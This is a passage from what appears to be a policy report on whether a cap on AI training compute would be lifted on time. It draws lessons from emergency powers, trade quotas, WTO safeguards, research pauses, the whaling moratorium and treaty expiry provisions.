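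The count of American emergencies fits Higgs's thesis less neatly. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that the number of ongoing emergencies under the 1977 act has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, without the jumps and partial retreats that the thesis predicts. Many of these declarations impose sanctions over foreign conflicts and do not follow a major domestic crisis. Presidents seem to have learned that emergency powers are convenient. This is close to Higgs's argument about changing beliefs, but it does not require each crisis to produce a large, lasting expansion of government power.

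The use of emergency powers for domestic policy has also grown. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared eleven in the first 17 months of his second term. In one, he claimed that the country lacked enough energy, and federal agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and reduce environmental reviews. Diamond, who works for an environmental law centre, points out that the administration was trying to block wind power at the same time. Trump renewed the energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

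The lapses of 2020 and 2026 and the end of the pandemic measures count against the strong thesis that emergency powers almost never recede. A weaker thesis remains plausible, that powers tend to last when the official who uses them can also renew them and when the people they burden cannot easily object. Even the weaker thesis rests on a small number of prominent cases, and historians and journalists are less likely to cover measures that ended quietly on time than those that became permanent.

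### Powers for governments and limits on companies

Emergency powers expand what a government may do, so the officials who decide whether to keep them often gain from keeping them. Goitein (2025) warns in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that leaders who want to rule by decree may be unable to resist exploiting or even inventing crises. Biden, for example, relied on the COVID-19 emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt.

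A cap on AI mainly restrains companies, and an international cap could also restrain a government's own military and intelligence agencies. Officials who want more capable AI for defence or economic growth would gain from ending a cap. If the cap followed the rules of the National Emergencies Act, a president could let it lapse after a year by not publishing the annual renewal notice. Presidents have used the same procedure to keep the Iran emergency in force since 1979.

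An unused power is also easier to keep than a strict limit. The Iraq emergency has survived partly because renewing it is very easy for the president. A binding compute cap would cost the largest AI companies money every day, and they could afford to fight each renewal.

In one American case, an emergency outlasted an order that relied on it. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order on AI that relied partly on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, in place since 2015. Among other things, the order directed officials to propose rules requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 but renewed the cyberattack emergency in March 2026.

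The record of emergency powers, like the renewal rates of state agencies, is therefore a better guide to what would happen to the agencies and powers that enforce a cap than to what would happen to the cap itself. Governments could use inspectors' access to data centres and a register of every advanced chip for other purposes, such as surveillance or trade disputes. Those powers could easily outlast the cap if companies and defence officials persuaded the government to drop it.

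## Economic studies of temporary quotas and the firms they protect

Companies sometimes defend limits on their own business. Economists have studied this most closely in international trade, where governments have repeatedly restricted imports of cloth, cars and steel for what they said would be a few years. These studies measure who gained from the limits, which helps in judging who might want to keep a cap on AI.

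### Quota profit

A quota limits the quantity that firms may sell or import. *Foreign Profits and the Political Economy of Quotas* (Godek 1991) gives the example of a country that buys 20 units of a product at a price of 10, with 12 units from domestic firms and 8 from foreign firms. If the government then limits imports to 5 units, the price rises to 11.2 on Godek's supply and demand curves, but the fifth imported unit costs only 8.5 to supply. The right to import one unit is therefore worth 2.7, and the five rights together are worth 13.5. This quota profit goes to whoever holds the rights.

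The government can give the rights to the existing foreign suppliers or sell them at auction. The table shows both cases, calculated from the same curves.

| | No quota | Rights given away | Rights auctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Domestic firms' profit | 48 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| Foreign firms' profit | 16 | 19.8 | 6.3 |
| Government revenue | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Buyers' loss | 0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

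If the foreign firms get the rights free, they sell three fewer units but earn more than before. They would still earn more if the quota cut their sales by 60 percent. An auction would lead them to oppose the quota, although the price and quantity would be the same.

Governments usually assign import quotas by past market share, which protects existing suppliers from competition with newcomers. This can look fair, since those suppliers built their businesses before the rules changed. But it also gives them a reason to defend the quota, because their rights become worthless when it ends. The firms that would have entered the market may not exist yet, so they can't lobby against it. Godek thinks proposals to auction quotas are naive because politicians give the rights away to win the foreign suppliers' support.

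### A one-year limit on cotton textiles

In 1961, importing and exporting countries agreed to control trade in cotton textiles for one year. SUNS (1988), a trade news service, describes the arrangement as breathing space for the cotton industries of richer countries. Those who drafted it did not expect the problem to disappear in a year. According to GATT, the forum in which governments then negotiated trade rules, the arrangement set up a committee to look for a longer-term solution.

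The committee's solution was a five-year arrangement, which began the day after the first one ended. Governments extended it for three years in 1967 and again in 1970. It covered only cotton, so exporters turned to polyester and acrylic. *The History and Current Status of the Multifiber Arrangement* (Taylor, Cook and Schill, 1978) reports that American imports of cotton textiles almost doubled between 1960 and 1970, while imports of man-made-fibre textiles grew more than tenfold. Similarly, developers under a cap on training could use more compute to run their models.

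Governments responded by widening the limits. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974 added wool and man-made fibres. It was due to last four years, but governments kept renewing it. *MFA-4, with wider coverage and more restrictions adopted* (Raghavan, 1986) reports that the 1986 renewal covered more plant fibres. The United States had an export agreement with one country in 1962 and with 40 by 1994.

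In 1995, importing countries agreed to remove the quotas in four stages over ten years. They could choose which products to free first, and generally left the most sensitive ones until last. Quotas representing 49 percent of their 1990 import volumes therefore remained until the final day, 1 January 2005. MacDonald (2006) explains in *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement* that the United States and the European Union still negotiated new limits on some Chinese textiles that year.

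Harrigan and Barrows (2009), in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, estimate that the quotas cost American consumers $63 per household a year. The estimate is fairly convincing because the quotas ended abruptly, and prices of unrestricted textiles provide a comparison. The paper reports that prices of restricted Chinese goods fell by 38 percent in 2005, while prices of unrestricted goods changed little. The Cato Institute, which campaigns for free trade, gives a much higher figure of $238 per household for 1986, but that figure covers all textile trade restrictions.

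Some of the gains went to producers who no longer needed protection. In 2004, Taiwan and India had nearly identical quotas for selling cotton trousers to the United States. Taiwan had moved on to more advanced industries and used only 70 percent of its quota, while India used 96 percent. MacDonald concludes that by then the arrangement was protecting the industry of a former American competitor.

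China's government officially gave export licences to firms that had used their quotas in the past, but it also rewarded political allies. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) compared Chinese exports of the same products to markets with and without quotas, before and after the quotas ended in 2005. New exporters with lower prices accounted for most of the growth after the quotas ended, and the firms that had been the largest exporters lost the most market share.

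Khandelwal and colleagues attribute 71 percent of the resulting productivity gain to ending the poor allocation of licences, and 29 percent to removing the quotas themselves. They estimate that auctioning the licences would have raised the industry's productivity by 15 percentage points. These figures are rough, because they had no direct measure of exporters' productivity and had to model how officials chose which firms received licences. The fall of the largest licence holders is firmer evidence, since it comes directly from customs records.

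### Japanese cars

In April 1981, under pressure from the United States, Japan agreed to limit its car exports there to 1.68 million a year. American carmakers had lost more than $4 billion in 1980 and wanted time to develop smaller cars. The limit lasted until March 1994, although, according to *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017), Japan's trade minister had announced that it would end by March 1984 "whatever the situation".

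American politics explains the first extension. By 1983, the carmakers were making large profits, but 1984 was an election year, and the two governments agreed on a fourth year with a limit of 1.85 million cars. Nelson reports in *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection* that Chrysler lobbied to keep the original limit, while General Motors wanted a higher one so that it could import more Isuzu and Suzuki cars to sell under its own brands.

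In March 1985, President Reagan announced that the United States no longer wanted Japan to limit its car exports. Japan kept the limit anyway, at 2.3 million cars. Nelson finds this unsurprising because the limit was earning Japanese producers about $2 billion in quota profit. Atsumi instead stresses the Japanese government's fear of new trade disputes, and considers the decision worth further study. Quota profit is a plausible reason for the first renewals, but it can't explain the later ones. From 1987 onward, Japan exported fewer cars than the limit allowed, so the right to export was no longer scarce.

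By then, the limit had weakened. In *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, Crandall (1987) already called it largely irrelevant because the yen had risen, the American market had stagnated and Japanese companies were building cars in the United States. In 1993, their American factories made more cars than Japan exported to the United States. Nelson adds that the limit had barely any effect in its first two years, when few Americans were buying cars. It therefore had a strong effect for only about four of the thirteen years it was in force.

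Crandall estimates that the limit raised the price of an American-made car by $750 to $1,000 in 1984–85 and brought American carmakers $6 billion to $8 billion in extra cash. He argues that because so few companies dominated the American market, the limit helped them hold back output and raise prices together. Japanese companies also shipped larger and more expensive models, since each car counted equally against the quota.

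The cost to the country as a whole is less certain. Atsumi summarises a 1999 study by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, which estimates a net American loss of about $3 billion, with a standard error of $7.5 billion, so the country may even have gained. The study also estimates that a tariff would have left the United States about $8.3 billion better off than the export limit did, because the government would have collected the money that went to Japanese producers. That estimate is just as imprecise, but the reasoning is the same as in Godek's example.

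In an older study, Elias Dinopoulos and Mordechai Kreinin found that the limit cost about $180,000 a year for each American job it saved in 1982. If Nelson is right that the limit hardly restrained exports that year, this figure is probably too high.

American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* credits the limit with saving the American carmakers and creating a new car industry in the South. But Honda began production in the United States only a year after the limit started, and Atsumi infers that Japanese companies had planned to build there before it took effect. Some of their factories might therefore have opened without it.

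### Rules that require trade protection to end

The limit on cars ended partly because a new treaty, the *Agreement on Safeguards* of the World Trade Organization (GATT's successor), banned such arrangements. The treaty also sets the rules for safeguards, which are temporary protections against a harmful surge in imports. A country may keep a safeguard for up to four years, or up to eight in total if an investigation finds that it is still necessary and there is evidence that the industry is adjusting.

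A country must loosen a safeguard at regular intervals if it is planned to last more than a year, and must review it by its midpoint if it lasts more than three years. The country must then usually wait at least as long as the safeguard lasted before restricting the same product again. Exporting countries can retaliate with their own restrictions. They must wait three years to do so if imports surged and the safeguard follows the rules, but can act sooner otherwise.

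These rules worked best against the American steel tariffs of 2002. The steel industry had already received three rounds of supposedly temporary protection since 1969. President George W. Bush imposed the new tariffs in March 2002, to last three years. The U.S. International Trade Commission delivered its midpoint report in September 2003. On 10 November, the WTO's appeal body ruled that the tariffs broke the safeguard rules (Patterson 2003, *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*). Bush lifted them less than four weeks later, when they had been in force for 20 months.

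Bush (2003) explained the decision in *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards* by saying that the tariffs had achieved their purpose. RFE/RL (2003) reported that lifting them averted retaliation by Europe and Asia. The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered more than the review. After the tariffs ended, the Federal Register's *Proclamation 7741* (2003) still required importers to have licences, which let the government monitor steel imports, until March 2005 or until a replacement system was ready.

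European steel is a less encouraging case. The European Union introduced a steel safeguard in 2019, and WTO time limits forced it to end on 30 June 2026. The next day, the EU replaced it with a stricter system that gives European steelmakers more protection. According to the European Commission's *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries*, duty-free quotas are about 47 percent smaller than in 2024, and imports above them face a 50 percent duty. *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that the EU adopted the new system outside the WTO's safeguards agreement and gave it no fixed expiry date. Britain introduced a similar system that July, according to Chambers' *Steel still standing*.

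These rules would need changes before they could work for AI. Exporters punish a country that protects its steel industry for too long, but a foreign government might welcome excessively long limits on a rival's AI companies. Required loosening is also less useful, because a fixed compute cap already loosens as methods improve. If the law also doubled the ceiling each year, the cap that lasted two years in the earlier example would last only about a year and a half. The requirement for evidence that the industry is adjusting would be easier to apply to AI. Under such a rule, a government could extend a cap only with evidence that developers were using the time to make their systems safer.

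### Who would hold the scarce right under a compute cap

A cap on the compute used to train one model differs from an import quota because it doesn't limit how many models companies can train or how many customers they can serve. A newcomer is allowed to train as large a model as anyone else. The cap creates a scarce right only if it lets some companies have something that others may not.

Existing models are the most likely source of such a right. Suppose a government caps training at 10^25 FLOP but lets companies keep using the models they already have. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4, would then own a model that no competitor could legally build by the same methods. A newcomer would need methods 50 times as efficient to match it within the cap. That would take 1.7 years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and about 3.6 years if it improved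 threefold a year.

The advantage would therefore fade as fast as the cap's effect. But if the government kept lowering the cap to match better methods, the cap would stay effective but also protect the owners of the old models, because newcomers would never catch up. The government could avoid this by ending the exemption after a few years, although customers would then lose models they rely on. The exemption matters less for models such as DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can download and run them. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would need no exemption, because it is above every known training run.

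*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose licences for large training runs. If regulators approve every applicant who meets a safety standard, licences won't be scarce, though the cost of qualifying may still exclude small companies. If regulators issue only a few licences and favour companies with experience of large training runs, they repeat the Chinese textile system. They might have good safety reasons for doing so, but licence holders would still gain from keeping the number small.

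An auction would give the government the quota profit, but it might not bring in new companies. Suppose an established company earns 100 if it has the market to itself and 30 if it shares it with a newcomer, which would also earn 30. The newcomer would pay at most 30 for the last licence, while the established company would pay up to 70 to keep the newcomer out. A limit on how many licences one company may hold would prevent this.

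Limits on chips or data centres work more like import quotas, because they restrict the total supply of compute. They would raise the value of existing data centres and of any building projects exempt from the limit. Deployment limits can also make access to models a scarce right, as in 2026, when only government-approved customers could use certain new models.

### Would leading AI companies gain?

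In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported an exemption for smaller developers in California's AI safety law, most of which applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They were arguing about disclosure and safety rules, which cost a large company little, whereas a compute cap would restrict the largest companies much more.

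In 2026, the strictest proposals came from researchers at MIRI and the AI Futures Project, who don't sell AI models, while Amodei asked for a slower pace but rejected a pause. These positions don't clearly support the idea that companies seek limits to protect themselves, because one would expect the leading companies to ask for a strict cap if it obviously benefited them. A sceptic could answer that a mild slowdown suits Anthropic better than a pause, because it would preserve the company's position without stopping its growth. Amodei's proposal is compatible with both self-interest and sincere concern, so it can't show whether he was seeking protection for his company.

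Whether a company would profit from a cap depends largely on how much larger models would increase its sales. Suppose two leading companies each have sales of 20 a year and spend 12 on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If a cap cut this spending to 2 and sales stayed the same, each company's profit would rise from 8 to 18. But if larger models would have attracted new customers and raised each company's sales to 35, its profit without the cap would have been 23, or 5 more than with it. Companies that expect AI to transform the economy should therefore dislike a cap, even one that protects them from newcomers.

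Those expectations could change while a cap is in force. Finke worries that somebody might pay to prolong an agreement that is no longer needed, which is more plausible than leading companies campaigning for a strict cap from the start. In 1980, Japanese carmakers paid for advertisements in American newspapers against import restrictions. In 1985, Reagan stopped asking for the limit, but Japan kept it. If an AI company opposes a cap when it begins, that is therefore weak evidence that the company will later want the cap to end.

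## Case histories of pauses on research and on whaling

Japanese carmakers profited from the limit on their exports, which helps explain why they accepted it. The biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 did not profit from their pause, and they ended it within a year. Governments adopted a pause on commercial whaling in 1982 and promised to reconsider it by 1990, but it is still in force.

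### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

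*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, proposed a pause until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". This condition set no end date and was vague enough that a serious discussion might satisfy it. Nobody could enforce the pause, but laboratories seem to have respected it.

The discussion that ended the pause took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 140 people attended, most of them biologists. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists five organisers, three of whom had signed the 1974 letter that started the pause.

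The participants had little direct evidence about the danger. They agreed on precautions that would let most of the experiments resume, without deciding whether the experiments were safe. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would continue to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

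In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these precautions. They set four levels of laboratory security and banned the riskiest experiments at institutions that received NIH money. NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979. By 1982, it had exempted most routine experiments and replaced the outright bans with case-by-case approval.

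### Erosion or successful review?

Much of the evidence for loosening the guidelines came after the pause ended. In 1977, specialists in gut bacteria met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into that strain and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Critics pointed out that some of the purified DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected it, so the experiment did not rule out every danger.

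The mouse experiment could have had the opposite result, and NIH would then have struggled to justify weaker rules. NIH also changed the guidelines openly, after public comment. The loosening was therefore closer to a reviewed renewal than to erosion. Asilomar is a weaker example of review, because the participants ended most of the pause before anyone had done such tests. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research since, which suggests the decision was right, but not that the participants had good grounds for it at the time.

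Critics of Asilomar objected mainly to who took part. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. The organisers chose whom to invite and left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private, and the biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the biologists' interest in avoiding regulation also shaped the scientific consensus that the risks were small.

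Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, tried a broader review. In July 1976, its council stopped the riskier experiments for three months, then extended the pause while a board of local residents questioned scientists on both sides. The residents recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The residents had no stake in the research but reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which weakens the charge that only self-interest could explain the result. However, they still relied on experts for their information.

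The guidelines still apply. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with rules that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified germs, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Higgs's theory predicts this kind of growth in scope, but wider rules would not count as a ratchet if they address real dangers.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

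Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed kind makes a virus or other germ more harmful or easier to spread, usually to learn how a natural strain might become a threat. In 2011, two teams reported that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work, but the pause lasted a year.

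The U.S. government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers to halt those already under way. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them.

An advisory board of scientists and security experts led the review that followed. The government also hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, which assessed the risks and benefits in a report of about a thousand pages. Gryphon lacked good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it could compare the risks of different experiments but not confidently estimate how likely any of them was to start a pandemic. A longer pause would not have solved this problem, because laboratories don't produce accident data on experiments they aren't running.

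In December 2017, after 38 months, NIH lifted the pause and added another layer of review for the riskiest proposals, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The pause ended after a review, but the new process was not very open. A government panel approved two of the stopped flu projects in 2018, and the public learned of it from a magazine the following year.

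The government planned to replace this system with a broader policy on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a different policy. The order set deadlines of a few months for new restrictions, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the government had missed them.

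The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily. Research that might fall under the ban must go to a new independent review body before it can receive funding. The ban does not cover purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

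The suspension continued after the policy came out. It will end once the agencies have published their guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave them until 18 October to set up the body and 17 November to publish the guidance. In September, 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics.

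Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of tighter regulation, thinks the new policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warns the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

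The government faced few consequences for missing its own deadline in 2025, because the suspension continued by default and the delay affected researchers instead. If funding had resumed automatically on the deadline, officials would have had a strong reason to finish on time, but dangerous experiments might also have restarted without any rules. The new policy requires a review at least every four years but has no provision for the ban to lapse if nobody carries one out.

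### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that regulates whaling, voted on 23 July 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast and passed by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. According to the commission's *The 'moratorium'*, they had also struggled to agree on safe limits because they knew too little about whale numbers.

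The decision had no end date, though people often call it a pause. The amendment in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set the limits at zero for the first season "and thereafter". It also required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider other limits, but not to adopt any.

The commission's scientists took the promise seriously and spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catches from estimates of whale numbers and records of past hunting. The method sets the catch at zero for any stock below 54 percent of its estimated original size and allows only cautious catches above that. This gave the commission a clear test that could have supported keeping or lifting the ban for a particular stock. Philip Hammond, the chair of the scientific committee, resigned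 in 1993 because the commission had not adopted the method.

The commission accepted the method the following year but decided that whaling could not resume without an inspection system. Governments then spent twelve years arguing over observers on ships, DNA records of whale meat, and who should pay. In 2005, Japan proposed a set of rules that would also have lifted the ban. The proposal received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, far short of the three-quarters majority it needed. By 2006, the talks had reached an impasse.

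To whaling countries, this looked like changing the requirements after the scientists had done their work. But there was good reason to demand inspectors, because a safe catch limit is of little use if hunters can ignore it. In the early 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported.

But inspectors would not have satisfied every member, because some governments opposed commercial whaling no matter how many whales there were. In 2018 a majority adopted a declaration that treated the protection of whales as the commission's main purpose. Lifting the ban still takes three-quarters of the votes, so if all 89 current members voted, 23 could keep it in place.

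### How whaling continued

The treaty lets any government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the ban, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, under American pressure, but then began hunting under permits for scientific research. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the ban.

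The table's totals are sums of the catches listed in the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches*. Each year's figure includes the Antarctic season that began that year. The totals exclude hunting by indigenous communities and illegal or unofficial catches.

| Year | Under an objection or reservation | Under research permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1991 | 0 | 288 | 288 |
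| 1996 | 388 | 517 | 905 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |
| 2008 | 574 | 1,004 | 1,578 |

Catches stayed high at first because Japan and the Soviet Union kept hunting under their objections. They fell to a low of 288 whales in 1991, all killed under research permits. The ban then weakened as hunters made more use of the exceptions. By 2005, research permits accounted for two-thirds of the catch. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. The 2005 catch was still less than a third of the 1986 catch. The ban probably explains much of the decline, but demand for whale meat was also falling.

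Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the commission, and the treaty stopped binding it on 30 June 2019, as Fitzmaurice and Rydberg explain. It now hunts whales commercially in its own waters. Its departure weakened the commission's authority but benefited some whales by ending Japanese whaling in the Antarctic.

The remaining members came under pressure again in 2026, when Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a path back to commercial whaling at a meeting in Hobart, Australia. Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day, 2 October, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Iceland resumed its hunt in June, but its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling. A ban would leave only Norway and Japan whaling commercially, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling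 ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

### Why the outcomes differed

Having few actors helps a pause only if those actors want it to work. In 1974, a small community of biologists could pause their research because many shared a worry and knew one another. Only a handful of countries still hunted whales commercially in 1982, but several wanted to continue, and the treaty let them exempt themselves by objecting. Few companies can train the largest AI models, but some may have strong reasons to continue. If a treaty let governments object to an AI cap in the same way, it might exempt the countries whose companies most needed to be restrained.

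The biologists also gave up unusually little by stopping. Recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), so the pause took no product away from anyone. An AI cap would affect companies with large sales and customers who already rely on their models. A short pause before a new kind of system reaches the market would more closely resemble the 1974 pause.

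Most members of the whaling commission also give up nothing under the ban, because they don't hunt whales. Olson's theory predicts that the few countries with much to lose would organise and win. They lost the votes, but some of them continued whaling. An international AI cap could end up the same way, with a large majority of countries voting to keep it and the few with advanced AI companies ignoring it or leaving.

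Researchers could measure the danger much better in some of these cases than in others. They could test altered bacteria on mice and count whales, but they could not wait for a pandemic to learn how often a rare accident would start one. The danger addressed by a compute cap is partly measurable, since developers can test models below the cap, but the most worrying models are ones nobody has trained yet. Measurement alone may not settle the matter either. In the whaling case, scientists produced a workable method, and the commission still could not agree to use it.

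Who could end a pause probably mattered as much as the evidence. The biologists could resume their work whenever they stopped believing in the pause. Virologists who depended on federal money had to wait for officials, and whaling countries inside the commission needed the consent of governments that disliked whaling. The American data centre bill described earlier would work more like the last two cases, since construction could not resume until Congress acted. Requiring such a decision makes it harder for companies to end a limit, but it can also keep the limit in place after evidence shows it is no longer needed.

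### The problem with famous cases

These pauses are not a random sample. Scientists retell the story of Asilomar partly because they are proud of it, and whaling stays in the news because people still fight over it. Pauses that end quietly get less attention, as do emergency powers that end quietly.

Historians' choices about which pauses to write about can distort the record. Suppose that 30 of 100 pauses outlast their purpose and 70 end on time. If historians write about 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, readers will know of 18 pauses that lasted too long and seven that ended on time. They would conclude that 72 percent of pauses last too long, when the true share is 30 percent. The error could run the other way if historians preferred success stories.

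The record of past pauses is also biased because people are more likely to agree to stop when they have little to lose. These pauses may therefore be poor evidence of what would happen when people have a lot to lose. To learn that, researchers would also have to study the proposals that failed, and nobody keeps a full list of those.

Three fields are also too few to separate the explanations. Recombinant DNA differed from whaling in the number of actors, the cost, how measurable the danger was and the default, so any of these could account for the different endings. The two American pauses on virus research make a better comparison, because the funder and much of the science were the same. Both began with a government order and continued until officials acted. The first ended after a long public review, while the second led to a permanent funding ban. This suggests that the politics of the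 time also mattered, since the second pause followed a pandemic that some people blamed on a laboratory.

A fairer test would be to start from a complete list, such as every funding suspension NIH has imposed since 1974, and record how each ended before choosing any to study closely.

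## Arms and ozone treaties with expiry dates or scheduled reviews

Governments register treaties with the United Nations, so researchers have a nearly complete list of them, which they lack for research pauses. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses a random sample of 234 of these agreements from 1925 to 2004, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most of them have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on the sample, reports end dates in more than 80 percent of economic agreements but only just over half of environmental ones.

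### Why governments choose end dates

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains end dates by uncertainty. Governments that can't foresee how an agreement will affect them would rather sign for a few years and then bargain again. Koremenos predicts that end dates become more common as the future gets harder to foresee and as governments become more averse to risk, and less common as they become more burdensome to use. The sample supports all three predictions. One group of coders judged what problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its provisions, so knowing about an end date was less likely to influence the judgment of uncertainty.

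In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) used an earlier version of the data, covering 145 agreements, and found serious uncertainty about future conditions in 80 percent of the economic agreements, 68 percent of the security agreements and 48 percent of the environmental ones. An AI agreement would almost certainly fall into the uncertain group, so the theory predicts that governments would give it an end date.

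A limited term helped coffee-exporting countries agree on export quotas in 1962. They wanted quotas to raise prices, but Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. The limited term let them settle on shares for a few years and then change them, as they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos regards the end of the quotas as a success because the problems behind them had been solved. That is generous, since the quotas collapsed in 1989 when members couldn't agree on new shares, and prices then fell sharply.

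End dates may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that governments took twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date as agreements with one. Some of this difference may be because governments choose permanent agreements for harder subjects. But the difference is also consistent with the idea that negotiators bargain less stubbornly over terms they can soon revisit.

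These studies mostly examine the terms of treaties. We can infer from them that an AI agreement would probably have an end date, but not whether governments would let it end then.

### How governments leave treaties

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau of 142 treaties, 60 percent of which let a member withdraw. Human rights agreements almost always do, but more than half of the security agreements do not. Members usually have to give six or twelve months' notice, and notice periods tend to be longer where members have an incentive to cheat. Arms-control treaties often require a departing country to give its reasons, but generally let it judge whether they are good enough.

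Countries occasionally withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of 5,416 agreements. The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that after a country leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. The prospect of fewer agreements might restrain a country that trades a great deal with its partners, but probably not one that expects advanced AI to make it far stronger than they are.

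### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop a costly race to build battleships. Their *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (official text, UK Foreign Office, 1924) capped the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of them could start building a new capital ship for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller share partly because the head of its delegation saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

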